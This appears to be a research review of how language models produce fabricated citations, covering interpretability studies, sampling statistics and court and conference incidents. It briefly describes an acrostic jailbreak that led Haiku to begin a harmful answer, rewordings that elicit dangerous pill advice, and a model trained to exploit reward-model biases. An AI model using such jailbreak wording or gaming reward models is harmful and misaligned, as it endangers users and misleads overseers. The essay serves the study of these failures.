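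Targeted removal did better than removing random neurons on four fields and tied on venues, with $p = 0.062$. This value is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The researchers dropped the tie, which left four pairs, and the lowest $p$ the test can give with four pairs is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The control result is also puzzling, because removing random neurons, at most a few hundred out of 1.77 million, lowered title accuracy by 16 points. That drop accounts for most of the targeted removal's 23-point lead on titles.

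Quadrupling the neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields, which is better evidence that they can cause errors but weaker evidence that they are specific to one field. Quadrupling the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. These fields may simply depend on the title, since an invented title has no correct authors, or the change may have damaged the model more generally, although 99% of its replies still fitted the template. Removing the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as removing the author neurons did. The DOI neurons matched their label best, since quadrupling them lowered DOI accuracy while accuracy in all the other fields improved.

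A cleaner test would give the model a fixed, correct title and scale the author neurons only while it writes the names. Any change in the names would then come from how the model produces authors, not from its choice of paper.

### Citing a document in the prompt

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and places them in the prompt so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. The model cites a document with a short marker such as "[1]", so it doesn't need to recall a title or author, but it still has to decide whether to cite and which document to cite.

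In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the first of these decisions in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only for information taken from it. Just after the answer, they measured $d$, the logit of the bracket that opens a marker minus the logit of a full stop. They then copied activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and calculated how much of the difference it restored:

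$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The first-layer MLP mattered at the word "Uganda" in the document, and the effect then appeared at "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activity at that second mention between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though both runs had the same question. The activity there apparently marks the name as also appearing in the document.

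Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 contributed next. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This would be expected if the model cites only when several conditions hold. Later components, including the MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24, made the bracket more likely relative to the full stop. The measure can't distinguish promoting a citation from delaying the end of the sentence.

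Multiplying the components that favour citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, scaling raised the number of correct answers that cited exactly the required documents from 4 to 124, which is still under 2% of the questions.

Van Dort and Heuss warn that a citation marker doesn't necessarily mean that the answer came from the document. Llama may well recall Uganda's capital from training and add the marker because the document mentions Uganda. The citation would be correct, since the document supports the claim, but misleading about where the answer came from. As evidence, they report that activity at the answer token was not among the most decisive influences on citing.

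The experiment suggests this could happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The unrelated documents were about other entities, so a document with a matching name was always relevant. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test whether the name alone triggers a citation. The researchers also didn't map how the model produces the answer, so answering and citing may overlap more than they suggest.

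Citing the wrong document is a separate error. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents. In the 8B model's reports, 107 of 572 citations pointed to a document that did not support the claim. A classifier based on attention and MLP activity at the citation number detected these with an AUROC of at most 0.737, and about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were correct. MLP updates were larger for correct citations, which counts against the simple idea that false citations occur when stored knowledge overrides the documents. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge instead helps confirm what the model reads.

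### Recognising a paper without recalling its authors

The familiarity account concerns whether a model answers, but the template used for the 108,000 references already largely forced an answer. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1, likewise notes that requiring a fixed data format effectively ruled out "I don't know". Error rates still differed greatly between fields, so a suppressed tendency to abstain can't be the whole explanation.

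Familiarity may still matter for the paper as a whole. A widely cited paper is more familiar and easier to recall in full, so a familiarity signal could help predict which references are entirely correct. It is less likely to predict which field is wrong in the rest. When a model gives a real title with the wrong authors, it seems to recognize the paper without recalling who wrote it. This resembles Haiku's answer about Karpathy, except that there the model recognized the person without recalling a paper. Nobody has measured whether anything like the known-answer features is active when a model gives a real title the wrong authors.

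In Llama's marker circuit, a matching name also helps trigger a response. But the match is between two parts of the prompt, so the name need not have appeared in the training data.

### A graph for each field

Nobody appears to have published attribution graphs for the separate fields of one reference. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. It graphs 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions with supplied documents. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and spread influence over more tokens. However, each graph merges all the features at a token into one node, so it can show which words mattered but not which concepts.

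Other studies offer ways to handle longer outputs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph per reasoning step and predicts from its structure whether the step is correct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines them into a graph for the sentence. This method could also work for an author list.

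For citations, a sensible starting point would be a reference with a real title and wrong authors, alongside one that the same model got entirely right. Researchers would trace the first token of each field and of each author's name, keeping the preceding text fixed. The graphs, with interventions to check them, would need to answer several questions:

- Does the support for a wrong name come from features for that particular paper or from features for its topic? If the model is guessing from the topic, swapping in another field's features should produce a name from that field.
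- Do features like Haiku's "can't answer" group become active again when the model reaches the authors or the DOI? If recognition suppresses them only at the start of the reply, the gate explains why there is a reference but not why its authors are wrong.
- Does one error cause the next? When the title is wrong too, replacing it with a correct one should repair the authors if the title caused their error, but not if the model lacks the names.
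- Does the model select a paper before it writes the title? *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planning in rhymes: the model must represent the later word before writing it, and that representation must affect the word. The same conditions could apply to an author's name.

The graphs would have to explain attention, because a model writing the author names has to retrieve information from the title several tokens earlier. Error nodes could also hide how the model produces rare surnames, which most need explaining.

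*Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which introduces the open library of that name, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, less than half the size of the Qwen model in the neuron study. Qwen2.5-14B, another of the nine models, would be a more practical choice if a suitable transcoder were available. It got the authors right in only 7.1% of its references in batches of 15, so there would be many errors to trace, but correct author lists for comparison would be harder to find.

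## From one prompt's graph to many hallucinations

A set of graphs covering every field of a false reference would explain only that reference. An explanation of why chatbots invent citations has to cover thousands of answers, most of which nobody will trace. To generalize from a few graphs to those answers, researchers need to know what a graph describes and how they obtained the cases they traced.

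### A trace of one run

The 2025 Neuronpedia review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several laboratories describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. An execution trace lists the steps a program took on one input. Suppose a program returns the absolute value of a number by checking whether it is negative and removing the minus sign if it is. On the input 5, the trace shows the program checking the sign and returning 5. Someone who saw only this trace could reasonably conclude that the program always returns its input unchanged, because the branch for negative numbers never ran.

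The Dallas graph has the same limit. It shows how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin but, as the review points out, it can't directly show how the model stores facts in general. The claim that recognising a name suppresses abstention is also general, but the evidence for it in Haiku comes from prompts about four people: Batkin, Jordan, Batson and Karpathy.

According to the review, researchers often find general algorithms by studying many related prompts together, as with the trigonometric account of addition. The review suggests merging graphs from many prompts automatically, or training replacement models that capture the shared structure directly, but leaves both to future work.

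It takes less work to test a general rule by using it to predict new cases. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a problem that required a cosine Haiku could not compute and included an answer suggested by the user. The graph indicated that Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a similar problem that Haiku could solve, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A comparable test for hallucination would measure the known-answer features for a few hundred researchers and predict, before seeing any answers, which of them Haiku would name a paper for.

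### Existence, frequency and cause

Statements about a mechanism of hallucination can make three different claims, which need different evidence:

- The mechanism exists. One carefully tested prompt is enough to establish this.
- The mechanism is common. This takes a count over a representative sample of prompts.
- The mechanism caused a given share of a model's hallucinations. This takes a representative sample of hallucinations, and evidence that each one would not have happened without the mechanism.

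A mechanism can be active in many hallucinations without causing all of them. In the account of Haiku, known-answer features suppress abstention whenever the model answers a question about something familiar, so they should also be active during correct answers. Finding them active in 90% of hallucinations would therefore not show that they cause 90% of hallucinations.

The shares of errors due to different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a model invents a paper only when it recognises the researcher's name and the user insists on an answer. Removing either condition would prevent all of these errors, so each condition's share is 100%.

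### What a sample can establish

Suppose a mechanism caused a share $p$ of all hallucinations of some kind, and researchers draw $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ turn out to involve the mechanism is $p^n$. If they do, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random cases, all showing the mechanism | 95% lower bound on its share |
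|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One confirmed case is weak evidence of how common a mechanism is, because a mechanism behind only one hallucination in twenty would still have a 5% chance of appearing in a single randomly chosen case. The Karpathy prompt wasn't chosen at random, so even that calculation doesn't apply to it. If the proposed explanation of that prompt is right, it shows only that the mechanism causes some hallucinations. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review, but these don't solve the problem because users chose the prompts themselves.

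Unreadable graphs cause a different problem. Let $r$ be the share of sampled cases with a readable graph, and $q$ the share of those graphs that show the mechanism. The other cases might all involve it, or none might, so its share of the sample can lie anywhere in the range

$$rq \;\le\; p \;\le\; rq + (1 - r)$$

If 25 of 100 cases give readable graphs and all 25 show the mechanism, it is present in between 25% and 100% of the 100 cases. If only 15 of the 25 show it, the range is 15% to 90%. Both ranges are 75 points wide, and tracing ten thousand cases would not narrow them unless a larger proportion were readable. If the 100 cases are a random sample from a much larger set, sampling error widens the range for that set further, lowering the bottom in the first example from 25% to about 18%.

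These numbers are realistic, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. They also ran into a milder form of the problem when they studied how Haiku plans rhymes. They found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned.

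The readable cases may not be typical, because transcoders are more likely to have features for famous names than for obscure ones. A mistaken recognition of someone famous may therefore give a readable graph more often than a blind guess about someone unknown, which would make mistaken recognition look more common than it is.

Researchers also tend to study errors they happen to notice. An AI researcher can see immediately that Karpathy did not write the ImageNet paper, but would have to look up a wrong answer about an obscure chemist. Suppose mistaken recognition causes 100 of 1,000 hallucinations, and people notice half of these but only 5% of the other 900. They would notice 50 errors caused by mistaken recognition and 45 others, so mistaken recognition would account for 53% of the noticed errors but only 10% of all errors. Sampling at random from the noticed errors would not correct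 this bias.

Small changes in wording can also change the response. Lindsey and colleagues traced a prompt that got Haiku to begin a harmful answer by hiding a dangerous word in the initials of four harmless words. Just after naming the dangerous item, Haiku had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. Replacing "Mustard" with "Metabolism" left the hidden word unchanged but made a refusal at that point highly likely. The graph of the original prompt therefore explains a response that a one-word change would probably have prevented. A study of hallucination needs to sample different wordings of each question as well as different questions.

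Results from one model may not apply to another. Bielik rarely abstains and Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default, so suppressed abstention probably explains few of their errors, even if it explains many of Haiku's.

### Reading many graphs together

Several groups have worked with large numbers of graphs, though mostly on subjects other than factual hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence across them. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected in the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how features affect one another regardless of the prompt.

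This result concerns refusing harmful requests, but the procedure would also apply to abstaining for lack of knowledge. Researchers could make graphs for 200 questions about unfamiliar people and check whether the same "can't answer" features keep appearing. They would need to report more than each feature's average influence, because a feature with 4% of the influence on every prompt has the same average as one with 40% on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest.

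The main obstacle to such work has been labour, since annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini instead. The model describes each feature from sample texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

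They tested the method on 100 questions that Gemma-2-2B could answer in two steps, such as the one about Dallas, and found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini had missed them. This comes close to measuring how common a mechanism is, but only for one well-studied type of question.

The intermediate step also mattered on questions the model got wrong. Doubling its features raised the probability of the right answer, and removing them lowered it, both on these questions and on those the model got right. So a mechanism can be present in nearly every case without explaining why some answers are wrong.

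Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed ten and judged two worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. A search like this is useful for finding hypotheses, but finding two such graphs in 1,000 doesn't show how common any mechanism is, and the researchers did not count false statements.

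A mechanism found on one type of question may also be harder to find on another. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped Gemma-2-2B's features automatically by how they respond to a few related prompts. They then ran 44,596 interventions in which they suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another, much like replacing Texas with California. The table shows how often the target answer appeared:

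| Two-step question | Pairs tested | Grouped features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Capital of the state containing a given city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Founder of the company behind a given product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a given work | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These success rates are generous because a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of features and strengths worked, though the random features had the same advantage. About three in four swaps worked for capitals, but that rate would have been a poor predictor of the rate for paintings.

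All these questions test factual recall, but the study did not examine hallucinations. Swaps towards a few states, including Vermont and Nevada, hardly ever worked, probably because the model gave their capitals a low probability to begin with. If the method works worst on facts that a model recalls poorly, it will also work poorly on the questions most likely to produce hallucinations.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by which parts of the prompts affect them and which outputs they promote across a whole dataset. To study the effect of wording, they included a dataset of about 150 rewordings of a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. An earlier study had found that the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%, depending on the wording.

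Arora and colleagues measured how each cluster's contribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers across the rewordings. They also removed or doubled the activity of each cluster on the base prompt, which produced harmful advice in 28% of unaltered responses:

| Cluster label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful after removal | Harmful after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
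| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

For the top two clusters, the correlations and interventions agree. The bottom two contributed more on wordings that produced less harmful advice, yet removing either one eliminated harmful advice. A correlation across many graphs therefore can't replace an intervention. These results concern harmful advice, but the same design would suit hallucination well. Researchers could ask a model for a paper by Karpathy in 150 ways and see how the wordings that lead it to invent one differ from the rest.

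Long answers need another kind of merging. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They chose 20 responses from three small models that had paid too little attention to the disclosure, and traced up to ten distinctive words in each, which gave 165 graphs. To merge the graphs for one response, they scored each node $v$ by

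$$\iota(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} r_t(v)$$

where $K$ is the number of traced words and $r_t(v)$ is the node's rank in the graph for word $t$. The rank is close to 0 for the most influential nodes and 1 for a node missing from that graph, so only nodes that matter for many words get a high score.

They then sorted the features of each model's responses into about 20 shared concepts. The concepts recurred across responses much more often than the connections between them. Only 13% of the connections in Gemma-2-2B appeared in at least two of its six responses. The figures were 24% for Llama-3.2-1B and 37% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with seven responses each. The Qwen graphs came from a related model because no transcoders were available for the original.

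Goel and colleagues call the merged graphs descriptive, not causal. The sample also has no good responses for comparison and concerns crisis support rather than facts. The merging method could still help explain fabricated references, since it would show which features influence the title, the authors and the year together.

### Predicting errors from a graph's shape

Instead of interpreting the features, researchers can check whether graphs of wrong answers have a different structure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* reports the largest gains from this approach. The researchers made a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning and reduced it to numbers such as the count of active features, their influence and the density of connections. A classifier then learned to identify wrong steps. Its AUROC depended heavily on whether the training and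 test problems were of the same type:

| Training problems | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on true/false logic | Tested on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| True/false logic | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| School maths problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Best method without a graph | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

A classifier trained on the same type of problem it was tested on clearly beat methods that did not use graphs. It was still far from reliable. At the setting that caught 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct ones. Classifiers trained on another type of problem usually did worse than the best method that did not use graphs.

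The classifier's results concern reasoning errors, where the problem supplies the information needed, so they don't bear directly on false facts recalled from memory. But if errors in arithmetic and logic leave different patterns, a single pattern for invented citations, wrong birthdays and bad summaries seems unlikely. The researchers also corrected two errors by changing individual features. In one, the model had multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum in brackets, and switching off a multiplication feature fixed the error. These two cases show that individual features can cause errors, but not how many errors they explain.

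In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to hallucination. They compared the graphs for 150 answers by Gemma 3 4B to questions about images, of which GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The two groups differed only slightly on the five measures used, which included path length and how evenly activity was spread over features. Paths reached back 64 tokens on average in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that correct answers from supplied documents draw on more tokens.

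A classifier using all five measures had an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 60%. Random guessing scored 55% in the same test, which suggests how noisy so small a sample is. Misdescribing an image is also a different error from misremembering a fact. Even a much better classifier would detect hallucinations without identifying their causes.

### From a graph to a cheap test

Nobody can trace and interpret every answer in a company's logs. The review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes a more practical approach, in which researchers use attribution graphs to suggest hypotheses, then test specific ones with probes and targeted interventions. Graphs suit the first step because they require few assumptions about what researchers will find. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every answer.

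In the model that had learned to please reward models, one feature for reward-model biases seemed to be active in any chat. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on 100 short messages, and the feature was active on all 100 in chat format but on only one without the formatting. The claim that Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default could be tested the same way. Checking those features on a few hundred ordinary chats, including requests for poems and recipes, would show how far the default extends.

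Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, developed linear probes that could check answers on a large scale. They used web search to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as real or fabricated, then trained the probes to detect the fabricated ones from a model's activations at each token. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

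These probes transferred fairly well. Their labels covered only entities, but they also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, and labelled answers from one model could train effective probes for other models. The citation probes of Chen and colleagues, however, were close to chance on any field they had not been trained on, so researchers need to check transfer for each new use.

The transfer between models shows that a probe can learn from text its own model processed but didn't write, so it may detect that a name looks false to a reader. This is useful for warning users, but it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the name produced it. To estimate what share of hallucinations a mechanism causes, researchers would instead need to train a probe on labels that record whether intervening on that mechanism prevented the hallucination.

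They would also have to correct for the probe's mistakes. Suppose it flags a share $f$ of hallucinations. If it catches a share $s$ of those that involve the mechanism and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, then the mechanism's true share is

$$p = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

With $f = 40\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $a = 10\%$, the share is 43%. If the probe's false-alarm rate $a$ on the logged answers is instead 25%, the share falls to 27%. A probe can separate two groups well on new data and still have a different false-alarm rate there, so the researchers should measure $s$ and $a$ on a random sample from the same logs.

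### A study that could estimate the share

Such a study would not need a readable graph for every hallucination. Once a few graphs have identified the relevant features, researchers can change those features on any prompt, including prompts whose own graphs are unreadable. This avoids the 75-point gap, provided that the features represent the same thing throughout the sample. Gemma-4-12B would again be a good choice, since Brzezinka has already found a direction for familiarity in it. A study of mistaken recognition could proceed as follows:

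1. Define the population before looking at any answers, for example all questions about named people in one month of chat logs. Draw questions at random, add a few rewordings of each, and collect several answers to every version.
2. Check the answers against reliable sources, with a second grader for part of the sample. Grading can change the result considerably: Arora and colleagues found harmful advice in 28% of responses to a prompt for which the original study, using a different judge, had reported 5.5%.
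3. Decide in advance what counts as mistaken recognition. One workable rule has two conditions. Lowering familiarity to a level typical of questions on which the model abstains must make the full response an abstention, and the model must also fail to produce the fact when asked in other ways. If it can produce the fact, the problem was recall.
4. Apply the intervention to every hallucination in the sample, and repeat it with random directions of the same size. If lowering familiarity restores abstention in 35% of cases and random directions do so in 5%, the effect specific to familiarity is about 30 points.
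5. Apply the same intervention to correct answers. If many of these also become abstentions, familiarity helps to determine whether the model answers at all, and only the recall test separates the mistakes from the successes.
6. Trace a random selection of the hallucinations that the intervention did not prevent, since these are the most likely to reveal other mechanisms.
7. Train a probe on the results, apply it to the remaining logs and correct for its error rates.

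If the true share is near 30%, a random sample of 100 hallucinations gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and 400 gives about 4.5. If 5% of answers contain a hallucination, finding 400 means grading about 8,000 answers. Answers to the same question tend to fail together, so researchers should calculate the margin from the number of questions, which would make it wider.

They might also want extra cases involving famous people, where recognition is most likely to matter, but they would then have to weight the results. Suppose 20% of hallucinations involve famous people, and mistaken recognition causes 60% of those but only 5% of the rest. Mistaken recognition would then cause 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% of all hallucinations. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers from each group would give 32.5%.

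The estimate would apply to one model and one set of questions. Repeating the study on Bielik-11B would help check the method. That model almost never abstains, so lowering its familiarity signal should restore few abstentions, and the estimated share should be close to zero.

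## What these mechanisms explain in recorded incidents

A study of that kind would estimate what share of a model's hallucinations a mechanism causes. It wouldn't establish why a chatbot produced one particular false citation, which is what judges and editors usually want to know. If mistaken recognition caused 30% of a model's hallucinations, a given invented court case could still have a different cause.

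### What it takes to explain one incident

Anyone who says that a mechanism explains an incident is making four claims:

1. The mechanism exists in the model that produced the answer.
2. It operates on that kind of prompt.
3. It was active in that run.
4. Without it, the model would have abstained.

Researchers can establish the first two using other prompts. The third and fourth concern a single run, so establishing them requires reproducing that run and intervening on it. The fourth also assumes that the model would otherwise have abstained. If a model names the wrong authors for a real article, it might otherwise have named the right ones, and the test is then whether removing the mechanism makes it do so.

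Models choose tokens partly at random, so even an exact replay may not repeat the error. Researchers would have to replay the prompt many times with the mechanism intact and many times with it blocked. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of replays that contain a fabrication in each condition. If blocking the mechanism never causes a fabrication that would otherwise not have happened, the probability that the mechanism was necessary in a run that did go wrong is

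$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If blocking it lowers the rate from 60% to 15%, for example, the probability is 75%.

Such a replay needs five things:

- The exact model version. Developers replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, so "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a set of weights.
- The full context, including the developer's hidden instructions, earlier turns and uploaded files.
- The sampling settings, which determine how often the model picks a less likely token.
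- The outputs of any tools, such as the pages that a search returned.
- Access to the weights, without which nobody can measure or change a feature.

### Invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes the conversation prompt by prompt.

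Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", to show "specific holdings in federal cases" and to "show me more cases". ChatGPT supplied them, and six of the decisions he cited in court did not exist.

Models normally don't cite sources unless asked. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions on academic topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation.

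According to Avianca's lawyers, Schwartz had not cited any existing authority for his argument. If there was none to find, ChatGPT should have declined or corrected him, so abstention is the right alternative to consider. At least three mechanisms could then explain why it answered:

- The Montreal Convention (the treaty on airlines' liability) and bankruptcy law are familiar subjects. They might have activated something like Haiku's known-answer features, although no matching decision existed.
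- ChatGPT might have had an internal signal against answering that was too weak to outweigh a direct request for cases.
- The version Schwartz used might have had little tendency to abstain on such requests, leaving nothing to suppress or outweigh.

All three predict the same text, so the transcript can't decide between them.

The transcript reveals more about where the content came from. The invented decision "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" cites other cases in turn, and Castel looked them up. Two of them are garbled versions of real decisions:

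| Case name | Citation in "Varghese" | Real citation |
|---|---|---|
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines | 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | 516 U.S. 217 (1996) |
| In re BDC 56 LLC | 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | 330 F.3d 111 (2d Cir. 2003) |

Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong court, year and page. Two matching volume numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, so ChatGPT had probably stored part of each citation and filled in the rest. Other citations in "Varghese" are entirely correct but refer to cases on unrelated subjects, and several refer to cases that don't exist. A single decision to answer, made at the start of the reply, can't explain this mixture.

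Schwartz filed the whole conversation with the court, so its text is unusually well documented. But Castel did not identify the model version in his findings, and only OpenAI has the weights. If OpenAI still has that version, it could in principle replay the conversation up to each request and block one candidate mechanism at a time.

These mechanisms would not explain how the cases reached the court. Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full text of "Varghese" and could not find it, but cited it anyway because he did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, had read it only for style. Neither man withdrew it after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases.

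### A misformatted reference in Concord v. Anthropic

The citation error in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers, involved a real article that Anthropic employee Olivia Chen had cited in a sworn declaration about sample sizes. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the error in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found the article through Google. Dukanovic gave Claude.ai the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

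Dukanovic described this as "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", while the *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (Concord Music, 2025) called it a hallucination. Both descriptions are defensible, because Claude garbled a reference to a real article and so described one that does not exist.

The likely mechanism depends on whether Claude opened the link, which Dukanovic does not state:

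| | Claude did not open the link | Claude opened the link |
|---|---|---|
| Where the title and authors came from | Memory or a guess | The text of the page |
| Correct response | Say that it could not read the page | Copy the title and authors |
| What went wrong | It failed to abstain | It failed to copy from its prompt |

Mistaken recognition or a weak abstention signal could explain the error only if Claude did not open the link. If Claude did open it, the error came from how the model retrieved information from its prompt, which depends heavily on attention. The original attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they would leave out much of the explanation.

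The errors suggest that the model did not open the link, though this is only an inference from one output. A web address often identifies the journal and sometimes the year, but rarely includes authors or a full title. Dukanovic says her team also had to correct the volume and page numbers, which a model reading the article's page would probably have got right.

Claude also made two smaller errors while formatting other references. It wrote "Sample Size Estimation" instead of "Computing Necessary Sample Size", and "Lower Windward Environmental LLC" instead of "Windward Environmental LLC". Dukanovic does not state what text Claude received for either reference. If the prompt contained the correct wording, these were copying errors, and they strengthen the case for a similar error in the main reference.

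This would be the easiest of the three cases to investigate. Anthropic, the model's developer, was a party to the suit, and Dukanovic states that her firm and Anthropic preserved all information related to the declaration. If that includes the conversation, Anthropic could check whether Claude fetched the page, replay the request on the same model version, and trace the first token of the false title.

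The human check failed differently from the one in *Mata*. Dukanovic's team clicked the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's claim, but did not notice that its title and authors differed from those in the footnote. The correct link may have made the error harder to spot, because the check that seemed most important succeeded. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge, Susan van Keulen, found it unclear how such an error "could have escaped correction" and struck the paragraph that relied on it.

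Something similar happened in 2026 in a suit against Amazon. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) reports that lawyers used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts of a brief, and that the tool introduced a false citation, which an associate missed. In neither case had the user asked the model to find a source. An explanation based on whether a model represents the answer as known fits such editing errors less naturally than it fits the question about Karpathy.

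### False references in NeurIPS papers

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero found more than 100 hallucinated references in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One false reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper credits "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) could not find it in any major database and regard its generic names as a clear sign that a language model invented it.

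They are probably right, and the reference looks like a guess based on the topic. But without a prompt, a conversation or a named model, none of the four claims can be tested. Running the likely prompts on several models would not identify the source either, because invented references tend to change from one run to the next. When Naser repeated each prompt three times, 88.9% of the references a model gave more than once matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

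Some false references may not have come from a model. Bienz and colleagues checked four supercomputing conferences for references whose title does not exist at the cited location. They found none in 2021 but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 only reworded the title of a real paper, while others matched no paper. They conclude that AI probably caused the increase but that nobody can prove it for a given reference. False entries also appear in databases such as Google Scholar, where a careful author might copy one in good faith.

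Xu and colleagues also found false references that predate ChatGPT. A 2022 security paper cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in that conference's proceedings. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences and found at least one invalid reference in 0.89% of those from 2020 to 2024 and 1.61% of those from 2025. If the earlier rate were due entirely to causes other than language models, they would account for about 55% of the affected papers in 2025. That figure is probably too high, since researchers were already using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

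Authors and reviewers both had a chance to catch these errors. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying bibliography entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Checking is also slow. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to examine the 2,530 references that the software had flagged, and more than half were valid.

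### What the court counts measure

The best-known collection of recorded failures of one kind is a database of court decisions kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

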